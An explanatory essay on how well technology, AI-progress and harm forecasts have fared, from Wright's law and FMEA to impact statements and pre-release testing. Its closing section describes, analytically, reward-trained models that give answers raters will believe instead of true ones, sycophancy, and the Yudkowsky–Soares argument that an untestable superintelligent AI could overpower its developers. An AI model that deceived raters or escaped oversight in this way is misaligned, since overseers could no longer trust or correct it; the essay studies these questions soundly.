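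cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

where b sets how quickly the cost falls. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of the original cost. By then the makers have produced about a thousand times as many.

The main rival to the experience curve is a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two give similar forecasts when output grows steadily. For example, if cumulative output doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls by about 10.6 per cent every year, as it would under Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two on past data and found that in most cases their forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

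Wright's law and Moore's law have different policy implications, however. Wright's law predicts that if a government pays for ten times as many batteries as the world has made so far, the cost of a battery will fall by about half. Moore's law implies that the government could wait and get the same fall. It is hard to tell from past data which is right, because cheaper products also sell more, so output would rise as costs fell even if manufacturers learned nothing from making more batteries.

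The forecaster also has to decide whose output to count. Suppose factories have made 500 units of each of two rival designs, and then make 1,000 more of one. If makers of the two designs learn from each other, the relevant output is the total, which has doubled, so the cost should fall by 20 per cent. If they don't, the relevant output is that of the one design, which has tripled, so its cost should fall by 30 per cent. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen, found that such choices can substantially change a projection even when the learning rate stays the same.

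### How quickly cost forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far a cost forecast is likely to be wrong. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so that each year it changes by a constant amount plus a random shock with standard deviation σ. The forecaster estimates the constant from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The variance of the error is then

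σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from the yearly shocks, which are independent, so their variances add up over τ years. The τ²/m comes from error in estimating the trend. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of σ²/m, and extending the trend for τ years multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². More years of past data therefore shrink only the τ²/m term.

Farmer and Lafond's own example is the solar panel. In 2013 panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. Over the previous 33 years the price had fallen by about 10 per cent a year, with σ = 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead:

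median forecast = 0.82 × exp(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

standard deviation of the log error = 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76

The 95 per cent range runs from about 3 cents to 67 cents. With only five years of history, the standard deviation would have been about 1.3 and the top of the range nearly $2.

This range is still too narrow, because a surprise in one year tends to be followed by another in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, which nearly doubles the variance. The range then runs from about 2 cents to $1.13, with a roughly 5 per cent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The same method gives a median of 27 cents for 2024. By the end of that year, Chinese factories were selling panels for around 10 cents, or 7 cents in 2013 money. That is far below the median but inside the 95 per cent range, though many buyers elsewhere paid more than this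 factory price.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by choosing dates in the past and forecasting what came next using only earlier data. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew as the forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts, though progress over the longest periods was slightly slower than forecast.

But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall. They chose these using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. One of the 13 was nuclear power. Its cost in the United States had risen, and for decades expert forecasts of that cost had been too low by a factor of about three. The formula is therefore reliable for technologies that people already know to be improving, but less reliable for a new one that may turn out like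 nuclear power.

### Experts against models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked past expert forecasts and model forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The models applied Wright's and Moore's laws using only the data available at earlier dates. Their ranges contained the actual cost more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it.

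Nearly all the forecasts were too pessimistic, both those from experts and those based on past trends. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and changing markets had altered the whole energy sector, a change that experts had not allowed for and past trends did not reflect. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers cautions that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. The six results are therefore not independent tests.

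Experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models'. Such overconfidence is common. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that true values too often fall outside experts' ranges. Social pressure may contribute. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper?*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 per cent fall in prices over ten years, even though solar prices have fallen that fast. He also warns that prices may stop falling, noting that scarce materials briefly made panels more expensive in 2021.

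Trend models need past data, which a new technology doesn't have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for forecasting costs without it. Experts assess how complex a design is and how much it must be altered for each customer, and researchers then base the forecast on how quickly costs fell for other technologies of that type. When the method's inventors tried it on solar and wind power, 83 to 100 per cent of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

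### Early and recent forecasts of AI

Early forecasts about AI have a poor record. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of amateurs, and predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones still open. If an open prediction comes true, that will therefore be poor evidence of the forecaster's knowledge.

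Recent forecasters have answered more precise questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists how likely it was that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and the specialists said 8.6 per cent. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a large panel of experts. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, within about nine months, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact. One upward revision doesn't prove that the earlier forecasts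 were biased, because good forecasters change their minds when they get new information. Repeated revisions in the same direction would be stronger evidence of bias.

One of the panel's questions will be difficult to score. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, the institute asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several scenarios, then reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is 51 per cent sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose the slow scenario gives the same answer as someone who is 99 per cent sure of it.

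Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores forecasts by 421 volunteers, recruited by an AI newsletter mostly from its readers and followers. They were unusually confident in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
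| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

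(The first column uses the scores of OpenAI's o3 model where available, although some people answered before they saw them.)

The volunteers forecast benchmark scores well overall, but their forecasts were too low for security and computer use and too high for fixing software. Flaws in the software benchmark may partly explain that last error. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and at least 59 per cent of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. These flawed problems make up about a sixth of the benchmark, so a better model might not have scored much higher.

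The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Its starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were taking in about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But even if the volunteers had applied their predicted growth to the correct figure, they would have forecast only about $22 billion.

They also gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent each time, though three questions are too few to judge much about the forecasters' accuracy.

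Epoch AI counts the forecasters' answer on weapons as an underestimate of how much AI helps beginners. But a company can raise a rating as a precaution, as OpenAI said it did for the first model it treated as high-risk in biology. In the summer 2025 laboratory trial, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. Whether forecasters guessed too low or too high therefore depends on whether the scorer uses a company's rating or a measured result.

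### AI 2027

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. They assessed its first year themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They scored each numerical prediction by pace, so a development predicted to take four months would score 0.5 if it took eight, and concluded that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

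That figure depends on how they combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The score also depends on which version of a forecast is used. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 66 per cent of the pace on their published graph, which contained an error, and at 104 per cent of the pace in a central run of their model.

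The scenario predicted that OpenAI's counterpart would have $18 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. It also predicted a valuation of $500 billion in June, which OpenAI reached in October. One of the graders later commented on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. The scenario's revenue figure for 2026 is $55 billion. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was near $70 billion, although a report in August had put it at just over $40 billion.

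AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. It explains that its estimate for early 2025 was too high from the start because METR had not yet published its trial with experienced programmers when the scenario came out. AI Futures Project's estimate of the speedup at the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year.

Other forecasters have underestimated progress. A reader's comment under a copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a review of a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to the review, she came close on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when they improved by about 200 per cent. That error was enough to throw off the overall forecast, because over five years, 30 per cent a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient,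 while 200 per cent makes them 243 times as efficient.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton predicted what AI could do and drew a conclusion about jobs, which should be scored separately. He was partly right about capability. By 2021 some systems matched specialists at spotting particular conditions, but none could read the full range of scans radiologists see. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, whose first results came out in 2023, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent without missing more cancers. Radiologists still read every scan in that trial, so it doesn't show that AI could replace them. Hinton's ten-year period ends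 in November 2026.

Hinton was wrong about jobs. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

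A forecaster could have correctly predicted how well AI would interpret medical images and still have been wrong about radiologists' jobs. Radiologists in a Vancouver study spent about 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that, each patient would need 18 per cent less of a radiologist's time. A 22 per cent rise in the number of patients would then keep radiologists as busy as before. Anyone forecasting employment also has to predict the number of patients, what the law will allow, and who will be liable for a missed tumour.

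### Have forecasters underestimated AI and overestimated its effects?

The scored forecasts only partly support the conclusion that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how fast it will change the world.

The accuracy of forecasts about AI capability depended on who made them. The superforecasters and specialists of 2022 were much too low, and the institute thinks its current experts are too. Epoch AI's volunteers were about right on average, while the *AI 2027* group expected somewhat faster progress than happened. Simon was far too optimistic about computer chess. People who already expect a great deal from AI are apparently less prone to underestimate it.

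Forecasts of AI's effects have been too high for some effects and too low for others, so no single bias describes them all. People overestimated how much AI would help programmers and laboratory novices in early and mid-2025, and how concerned the public would be. They underestimated the number of jobs for radiologists and, by a wide margin, revenue from AI. High revenue is compatible with smaller benefits than expected, because a company may pay for AI well before it has reorganised its work to benefit from it.

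The claim is also that the same forecasters make both mistakes, but most of this evidence compares different people. Epoch AI's survey is an exception because its volunteers answered both kinds of question. Their forecasts were slightly too low on most benchmarks, much too low on revenue and too high on public concern, so they fit only half of the pattern. The forecasts also covered a single year, and one strong new model can raise all five benchmark scores and the revenue of the company that sells it, so the seven answers amount to far fewer than seven independent tests.

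## Studies of methods for anticipating harm before release

Long-range forecasters mostly predict technology that other people will build. A designer about to release a product has a narrower task, which is to list the harms it might do while there is still time to prevent them. Once the product has been in use for a while, researchers can work out the list's hit rate, as they do for old forecasts, and also its coverage:

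coverage = listed harms that happened / all harms that happened

Suppose a product eventually causes ten kinds of harm. A team that listed 100 possibilities, including eight of those ten, has a coverage of 80 per cent (the share of actual harms it listed) and a hit rate of 8 per cent (the share of listed harms that happened). A team that listed only ten possibilities, five of which happened, scores 50 per cent on both. The long list is more useful if each item is quick to check, but the short list is more useful if each takes a month. A low hit rate can also be a good sign, because listing some harms may have led designers to prevent them.

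Studies of these methods usually count how many possible harms people think of, or ask judges whether the harms are plausible. Most measure neither hit rate nor coverage. A longer list may only add harms that never happen. Plausible harms may never happen either, and some harms that did happen would have sounded far-fetched beforehand, such as a crowd shaking a footbridge by walking across it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

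Aerospace and car engineers have long used a method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and hospitals took it up in the early 1990s. A team from several disciplines goes through a product part by part, or a process step by step, and lists the ways each could fail, with the causes and effects. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and detectability (10 means the hardest to notice), then multiplies the ratings:

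risk priority number = severity × likelihood × detectability

The failures with the highest numbers get attention first. For an electric kettle, the results might look like this:

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limescale builds up and water boils slowly | 2 | 9 | 6 | 108 |
| Cord cracks and exposes a live wire | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
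| Lid falls open and hot water spills | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| Switch sticks and the kettle boils dry | 6 | 3 | 4 | 72 |

The team would start with the limescale, which is a nuisance, and only then deal with the cord, which could kill somebody.

Real teams get results like this too. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, the highest-ranked failure was coaching a patient's breathing unnecessarily, which can enlarge the area treated. It had a severity of 5 and a risk priority number of 400. Overriding a failed check of the radiation dose had a severity of 9 but a risk priority number of 360. The team also ranked the failures by severity first, using the other ratings only to break ties, and this reversed the order of these two failures. But that method would rank an almost impossible disaster above a serious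 failure that happens every week.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why multiplying the ratings is a mistake. The ratings only rank failures, so a severity of 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. On the scale used in their study, a likelihood of 5 meant one failure every six months and a 9 meant one every three or four days. Moving from 5 to 9 therefore makes a failure about 50 times as frequent but multiplies its risk priority number by only 1.8.

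Multiplication would make sense with real quantities. Suppose limescale costs a million kettle owners £1 each a year, and cracked cords kill one owner a year. A team that values a life at £2 million should then treat the cords as twice as serious. But the team would need data on costs and deaths, and ratings are attractive partly because people can give them without such data.

People scoring the same failures often disagree. In the radiotherapy study, individual scorers differed by more than five points on at least one scale for 17 of the 34 failures. If one person rates a likelihood at 2 and another at 8, their risk priority numbers will differ by a factor of four even if they agree on everything else. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, one group's individual risk priority numbers went as high as 320, but no failure averaged more than 207.

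Published scores can hide disagreements between scorers. For *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored the failures separately, and the team then settled the differences by discussion without recording the size of these differences.

Shebl and colleagues also came close to measuring coverage. Two teams at English hospitals had used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. The researchers compared the teams' lists of failures with 22 incidents in the hospitals' own records. Thirteen of the incidents (59 per cent) were of types the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported kind of failure.

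With only 22 incidents, the true coverage could be from about 36 to 79 per cent. The incidents dated from 2006 to January 2009, and the hospitals recruited the teams in 2009, so the teams had overlooked failures that had already happened where they worked. They would probably have found new failures harder to foresee.

The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, whereas staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams' maps matched what a researcher saw on the wards, and Shebl and colleagues still think FMEA helps people understand a process. But they suggest that teams need sources of information besides their own experience. An obvious one is the incident database, where these teams would have found reports of the missed doses.

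FMEA also takes time that hospital staff may not have. During the six-month trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff at a children's hospital proposed 19 topics, completed eight, and dropped seven for lack of time.

### Technology assessment

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for finding ways that something can fail, but many harms come from products that work as intended. CFCs, for example, worked very well as refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. Technology assessment is a broader study of a technology's possible effects, usually done to advise a government.

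The best-known body for anticipating the effects of technology was the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Its staff consulted panels of experts and interested groups, and produced about 750 reports, which normally set out the likely consequences of several policies without recommending one.

The predictions in the US Office of Technology Assessment's reports are hard to check, because most of them described what would happen if Congress chose a particular policy, and Congress could choose at most one of the options. In 1988, for example, the office warned that the software for President Reagan's proposed missile defence system might well fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it in a war. The United States never built the system, so nobody can say whether the warning was right. Anyone checking the reports would have to concentrate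 on policies that Congress adopted, and allow for harms that the warnings helped to prevent.

Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, describes three ways of reasoning about a new technology: comparing it with an older one, studying how it would fit into people's existing habits, and modeling the whole system it will join. He cites a hospital computer system that was meant to reduce medical errors, but patient deaths rose significantly after it was introduced. An analyst who compared it with other record-keeping software might have expected only benefits and missed problems that watching doctors and nurses at work might have revealed.

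Andrews applies his scheme to four past cases, including CFCs and the drug thalidomide, but calls the lessons suggestive rather than conclusive. Picking the right analogy is much easier when the harm is already known. In a fairer test, analysts would choose their analogies before a product's release, and those choices would be scored several years later.

Other researchers ask people who may be affected by a technology what harms they foresee. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), several groups of stakeholders wrote scenarios about generative AI in the news business. The scenarios included new themes, and the groups worried about different things. This suggests that a wider range of people will think of more possible harms, but it doesn't show that they can predict which ones will happen.

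### Impact statements and the researchers who write them

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper in 2020 to discuss its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements from the accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. In about 10 per cent of the papers, and 25 per cent of those on theory, the researchers in effect declined to give a statement, although the organisers had allowed this for very theoretical work. On average, a statement used "positive" and its synonyms 4.6 times and "negative" and its synonyms 3.6 times.

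Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 broader impact statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some researchers described particular uses in detail, such as parole decisions, but others named only a broad field or said that the consequences would depend on the application. Some mentioned no harms. A statement that a method "could be misused" is of little use to a reader if the researchers don't say by whom or how, because almost no outcome could prove it wrong.

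The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model. It listed spam, phishing, disinformation and fraudulent student essays among the possible misuses, and people have since used language models for all of them. The statement covered misuse well, but a statement that long can list a great many harms, and it gave no probabilities that anyone could score.

Researchers had little reason to write a revealing broader impact statement, because NeurIPS did not reject papers solely for their statements. It did have a separate ethics review. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers after reviewers raised concerns. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that their authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. In 2021 NeurIPS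 replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asks whether authors have discussed potential harms.

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computing researchers at North American universities for *That's important, but*. All said it was important to consider the unintended consequences of research, and 18 had experienced them in their own work. Yet none routinely looked for them in advance. This finding is fairly credible despite the small sample, because people don't usually admit to neglecting something important unless they do.

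The researchers gave several reasons. They had no established method, and universities rewarded them for publishing quickly (an example of what Merton called immediate interest). Some relied on university ethics boards, but US rules bar those boards from considering a project's effects on society at large. Others assumed that their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that few people would use a research prototype. One team expected little attention when it released a demonstration, but the public sent it over a million inputs designed to make it fail.

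Thirteen of the 18 said that an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions, and some altered or abandoned the project. They seemed willing to act on evidence of harm, but most waited for it to appear. One language researcher said it was extremely hard to predict what could go wrong without seeing a system in real use. If that is right, giving researchers more time and better incentives would help, but they would still miss harms that appear only when people use the system.

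### Language models that suggest possible harms

A language model can list a technology's possible harms in seconds, so lack of time is no longer a good reason to skip this step. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) compared such lists with the harms reported in news stories and found signs of bias in the range of harms that leading models produced. A follow-up, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), found that a small model trained further on news articles could suggest harms of similar quality to those from GPT-4, a much larger model. But journalists report some kinds of harm more readily than others, and a model trained on their stories will tend to favor the same kinds.

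Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, used models to help people think of harms for themselves. A model simulated a scene, such as a doctor using a stress monitor on a patient, then turned it into a five-sentence story. The researchers measured success by how widely people's answers ranged over 17 types of harm. People who had read the stories spread their answers fairly evenly, while 79 per cent of the answers from those who hadn't were about privacy and well-being.

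The stories apparently broadened people's thinking, but real harms aren't spread evenly across 17 types. If most of the harm from healthcare AI turns out to involve privacy and well-being, people who hadn't read the stories will have predicted it better. Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, another language model, to judge which stories showed more realistic behaviour with meaningful consequences. It usually picked theirs over those from a simpler method, but this measures only how plausible the stories are as judged by a model.

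*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that uses past AI incidents to anticipate harm from new products. Given a product description, the tool searches 2,034 incidents for the five most relevant and suggests how something similar might happen again. This resembles the incident database that the hospital teams could have used. Tang and colleagues evaluated the tool mainly by having a language model choose between its recommendations and those from a generic method. The model chose the tool's recommendations 86.2 per cent of the time.

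The result was almost the same, at 85.3 per cent, for products that appeared in the twenty months after the original data ended. This shows that the tool can handle new products, but not that its warnings came true. After 21 people tried the tool, Tang and colleagues added features these people suggested, and its success rate rose to 91.4 per cent. But the researchers had also revised the judge's criteria to reflect the same people's comments, so some improvement was likely.

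Tang and colleagues could probably run a harder test with data they already have. They collected 1,688 incidents from November 2024 to June 2026. If they gave the tool only the older incidents and asked it about products from before that period, they could check how many of its warnings matched something that later happened. (AI developers also test their models directly before release, which can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to list.)

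### Checking lists against incidents

Three recent studies compare lists of AI risks with recorded incidents, although none tests a language model's suggestions. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that researchers had already defined and classified most of the harms in a set of real incidents. A list therefore covers incidents well if it includes every harm anyone has thought of and uses broad categories. But the maker of a particular product also needs to know which of these harms to expect.

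Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, examined what individual companies had disclosed about AI risks. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks, including those from AI. The researchers sorted 1,901 AI incidents into 24 types of risk and checked the filings of the companies responsible. In about 45 per cent of cases, the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In half, the company disclosed it neither before the incident nor in its next filing.

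The filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of news. One omitted harm came from changes to Google's search engine, which cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. But lawyers write these filings for investors, so a company may have foreseen a harm and left it out because it wouldn't cost shareholders money.

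Coverage also depends on how broadly the researchers define each risk. When Allmendinger and colleagues used seven categories instead of 24, the share of incidents that companies had never disclosed fell from 50 to 42 per cent. It fell to 26 per cent when they counted a warning about any AI harm as disclosure. Vague warnings can therefore make a company appear to have foreseen more than it did.

Companies may also warn about everything. Earlier research cited by Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that warned of cyberattacks were more likely to suffer one later. This link weakened after the regulator issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to give such warnings whether or not they were especially exposed. When every company gives the same warning, coverage is excellent, but investors can't use the warning to tell which companies are in danger.

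A useful list also needs to rank the risks sensibly. OWASP, a software security non-profit, ranks the ten main security risks of language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the votes of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 recorded incidents. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was about 0.20, and its 90 per cent interval included zero.

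The practitioners may still have been right, because they voted on how important each risk was, and a rare attack can be important if it does enough damage. The incident data were also poor. Language models had sorted the incidents into categories, and only 13 per cent of the incidents in one category belonged there. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead the OWASP project, call their analysis exploratory. The published ranking gives the vote three times as much weight as the incidents.

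### Behavioural experiments on future technologies

Any list of harms depends on someone guessing how people will behave. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose replacing some of this guessing with experiments in which researchers simulate a technology that doesn't exist yet, randomly assign people to different versions of it, and measure how they behave. They present this as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma, because the experiments could provide evidence of how people would use a technology before its design becomes hard to change.

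In the simplest experiments, people imagine a technology from a written description. More realistic experiments use pictures, mock apps or virtual reality, or have a hidden person control a robot that appears to act by itself. In the most realistic ones, researchers build a whole environment. The New World's *Predicting the traffic jam, not the automobile* gives the example of Mars500, a European and Russian project that confined volunteers together for a long period to study the psychological effects of spaceflight.

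Rahwan and colleagues' main example is their own work on driverless cars. Starting in 2016, they asked people whom such a car should save if it couldn't avoid a crash. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy cars that protected the passengers. A later online experiment, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world.

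A serious objection to these experiments is that the choices were imaginary, and people may choose differently when the consequences are real. Rahwan and colleagues accept that participants may not behave like future users. A Belgian experiment published in 2018 suggests that the difference can be large. Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice were about to get an electric shock unless the participant pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. (No mouse was actually shocked.) People who only imagined this choice were about twice as likely to not press the button as people who believed it was real, and individuals' answers to imaginary dilemmas did not predict what they did when they believed the mice were at risk.

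More realistic simulation may reduce this problem, but it won't remove it. Drivers in a realistic simulator still know that a crash won't hurt them, so it is a poor place to test whether antilock brakes encourage people to take more risks. The Mars500 volunteers really were confined, but they knew they were on Earth. The problem is smaller when researchers can make the stakes real, for example by paying players according to their choices in games that test whether people cooperate with machines. Such experiments found that people cooperated less with a cooperative machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

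Even participants who behave naturally may be reacting to the wrong technology. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities, but the field developed in other directions. Society can change too, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots. Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that have at least reached a small working prototype, and effects that appear quickly and aren't too disruptive. Those limits would leave out many of the wider effects that designers find hardest to foresee, such as a gradual change in what people consider acceptable.

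Rahwan and colleagues say that their work on driverless cars has influenced policy, but that influence doesn't show that the work predicted behaviour. Waymo had driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2024, so researchers can now compare some earlier findings about passengers with what passengers do. But nobody could yet buy a fully driverless car when Rahwan and colleagues wrote, so their finding about buyers remained untested.

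## Predicting what a trained AI model will do

The designer of a footbridge chooses its span, cables and damping, and can calculate from those choices how the bridge will move. The developers of a large language model choose its training data, an objective and a training procedure. Training then sets billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine how the model responds. Nobody can yet work out most of a model's behaviour by inspecting its parameters, so developers have to run the model to find out what it does.

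OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of training for ChatGPT. The company starts with a model that has already learned to continue text, and trains it on good answers written by people or by other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, a set of reward signals rates the answer, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Some signals rate whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight to give each signal, as an engineer decides the thickness of a beam, but no formula connects those weights to what the model will tell someone who is thinking of quitting their job.

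### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Designers can sometimes do without the details. Simon's chess programmers predicted that their program would beat them, although they couldn't have predicted its moves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made a general argument from cases like this:

1. The program chooses its moves because they lead towards a win.
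2. It is much better than its opponent at finding such moves.
3. Therefore it will probably win, whichever moves it plays.

The Elo rating system puts a number on the conclusion. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. The formula contains nothing about openings or endgames, so somebody who barely knows the rules can use it.

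Even a thermostat allows this kind of prediction. If the owner sets it to 20 °C, the room will stay near 20 °C, although nobody can predict when the heating will come on without knowing the weather and the number of guests. But the owner has to know the setting, and the chess forecaster has to know that the program plays to win. In antichess, a chess variant, a player wins by losing all their pieces. Anyone who mistook a strong antichess program for an ordinary chess program would expect it to win easily at chess, but it would give away its queen, and the better it was at antichess, the less accurate the prediction would be.

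Programmers knew the goal of the older chess programs because they had written it into the code, which searched for moves leading to positions that a formula scored highly. In reinforcement learning, the objective determines how training changes the model's parameters, but the finished model doesn't use it, and several tendencies can earn the same score. Suppose people rate a model's answers for accuracy. A model that gives true answers and a model that gives answers the raters will believe get identical ratings on every question the raters can check. The two models behave differently on the questions raters can't check, which are often the ones people most want a model to answer.

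### Whether measurement can replace knowledge of the goal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think developers have no reliable way to learn an advanced AI's goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training selects a model for how it behaves during training.
2. Many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training.
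3. These goals would lead to different behaviour once the model had new options.
4. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to overpower them, and a superintelligent AI would have options that no such test had offered.
5. Therefore tests can't tell developers what a superintelligent AI would do.

Combined with the chess argument, this gives a bleak forecast. People can predict that such an AI would get what it wanted, but not what that would be. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, a sweetener that supplies almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded would have struggled to predict that.

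The comparison supports the third premise, but nobody was checking evolution's results. A tester who had offered early humans a range of sweet and starchy foods might have discovered that they liked sweetness for its own sake. Developers can run tests like that throughout training, and retrain the model if they dislike what they find. The fourth premise therefore matters most. If behaviour changes gradually as models become more capable, tests on weaker models help predict what stronger ones will do. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that the most important change is one nobody can test in advance, and no experiment on present models can settle whether they are right.

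Other researchers expect more from measurement. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) treat predicting a model's behaviour before release as a natural benchmark for how well its developers understand it. They count how often the model misbehaves in realistic conversations and expect a similar rate in similar conversations. This requires no theory of the model's goals, just as an insurer can predict the number of car crashes next year without knowing why any particular driver will crash.

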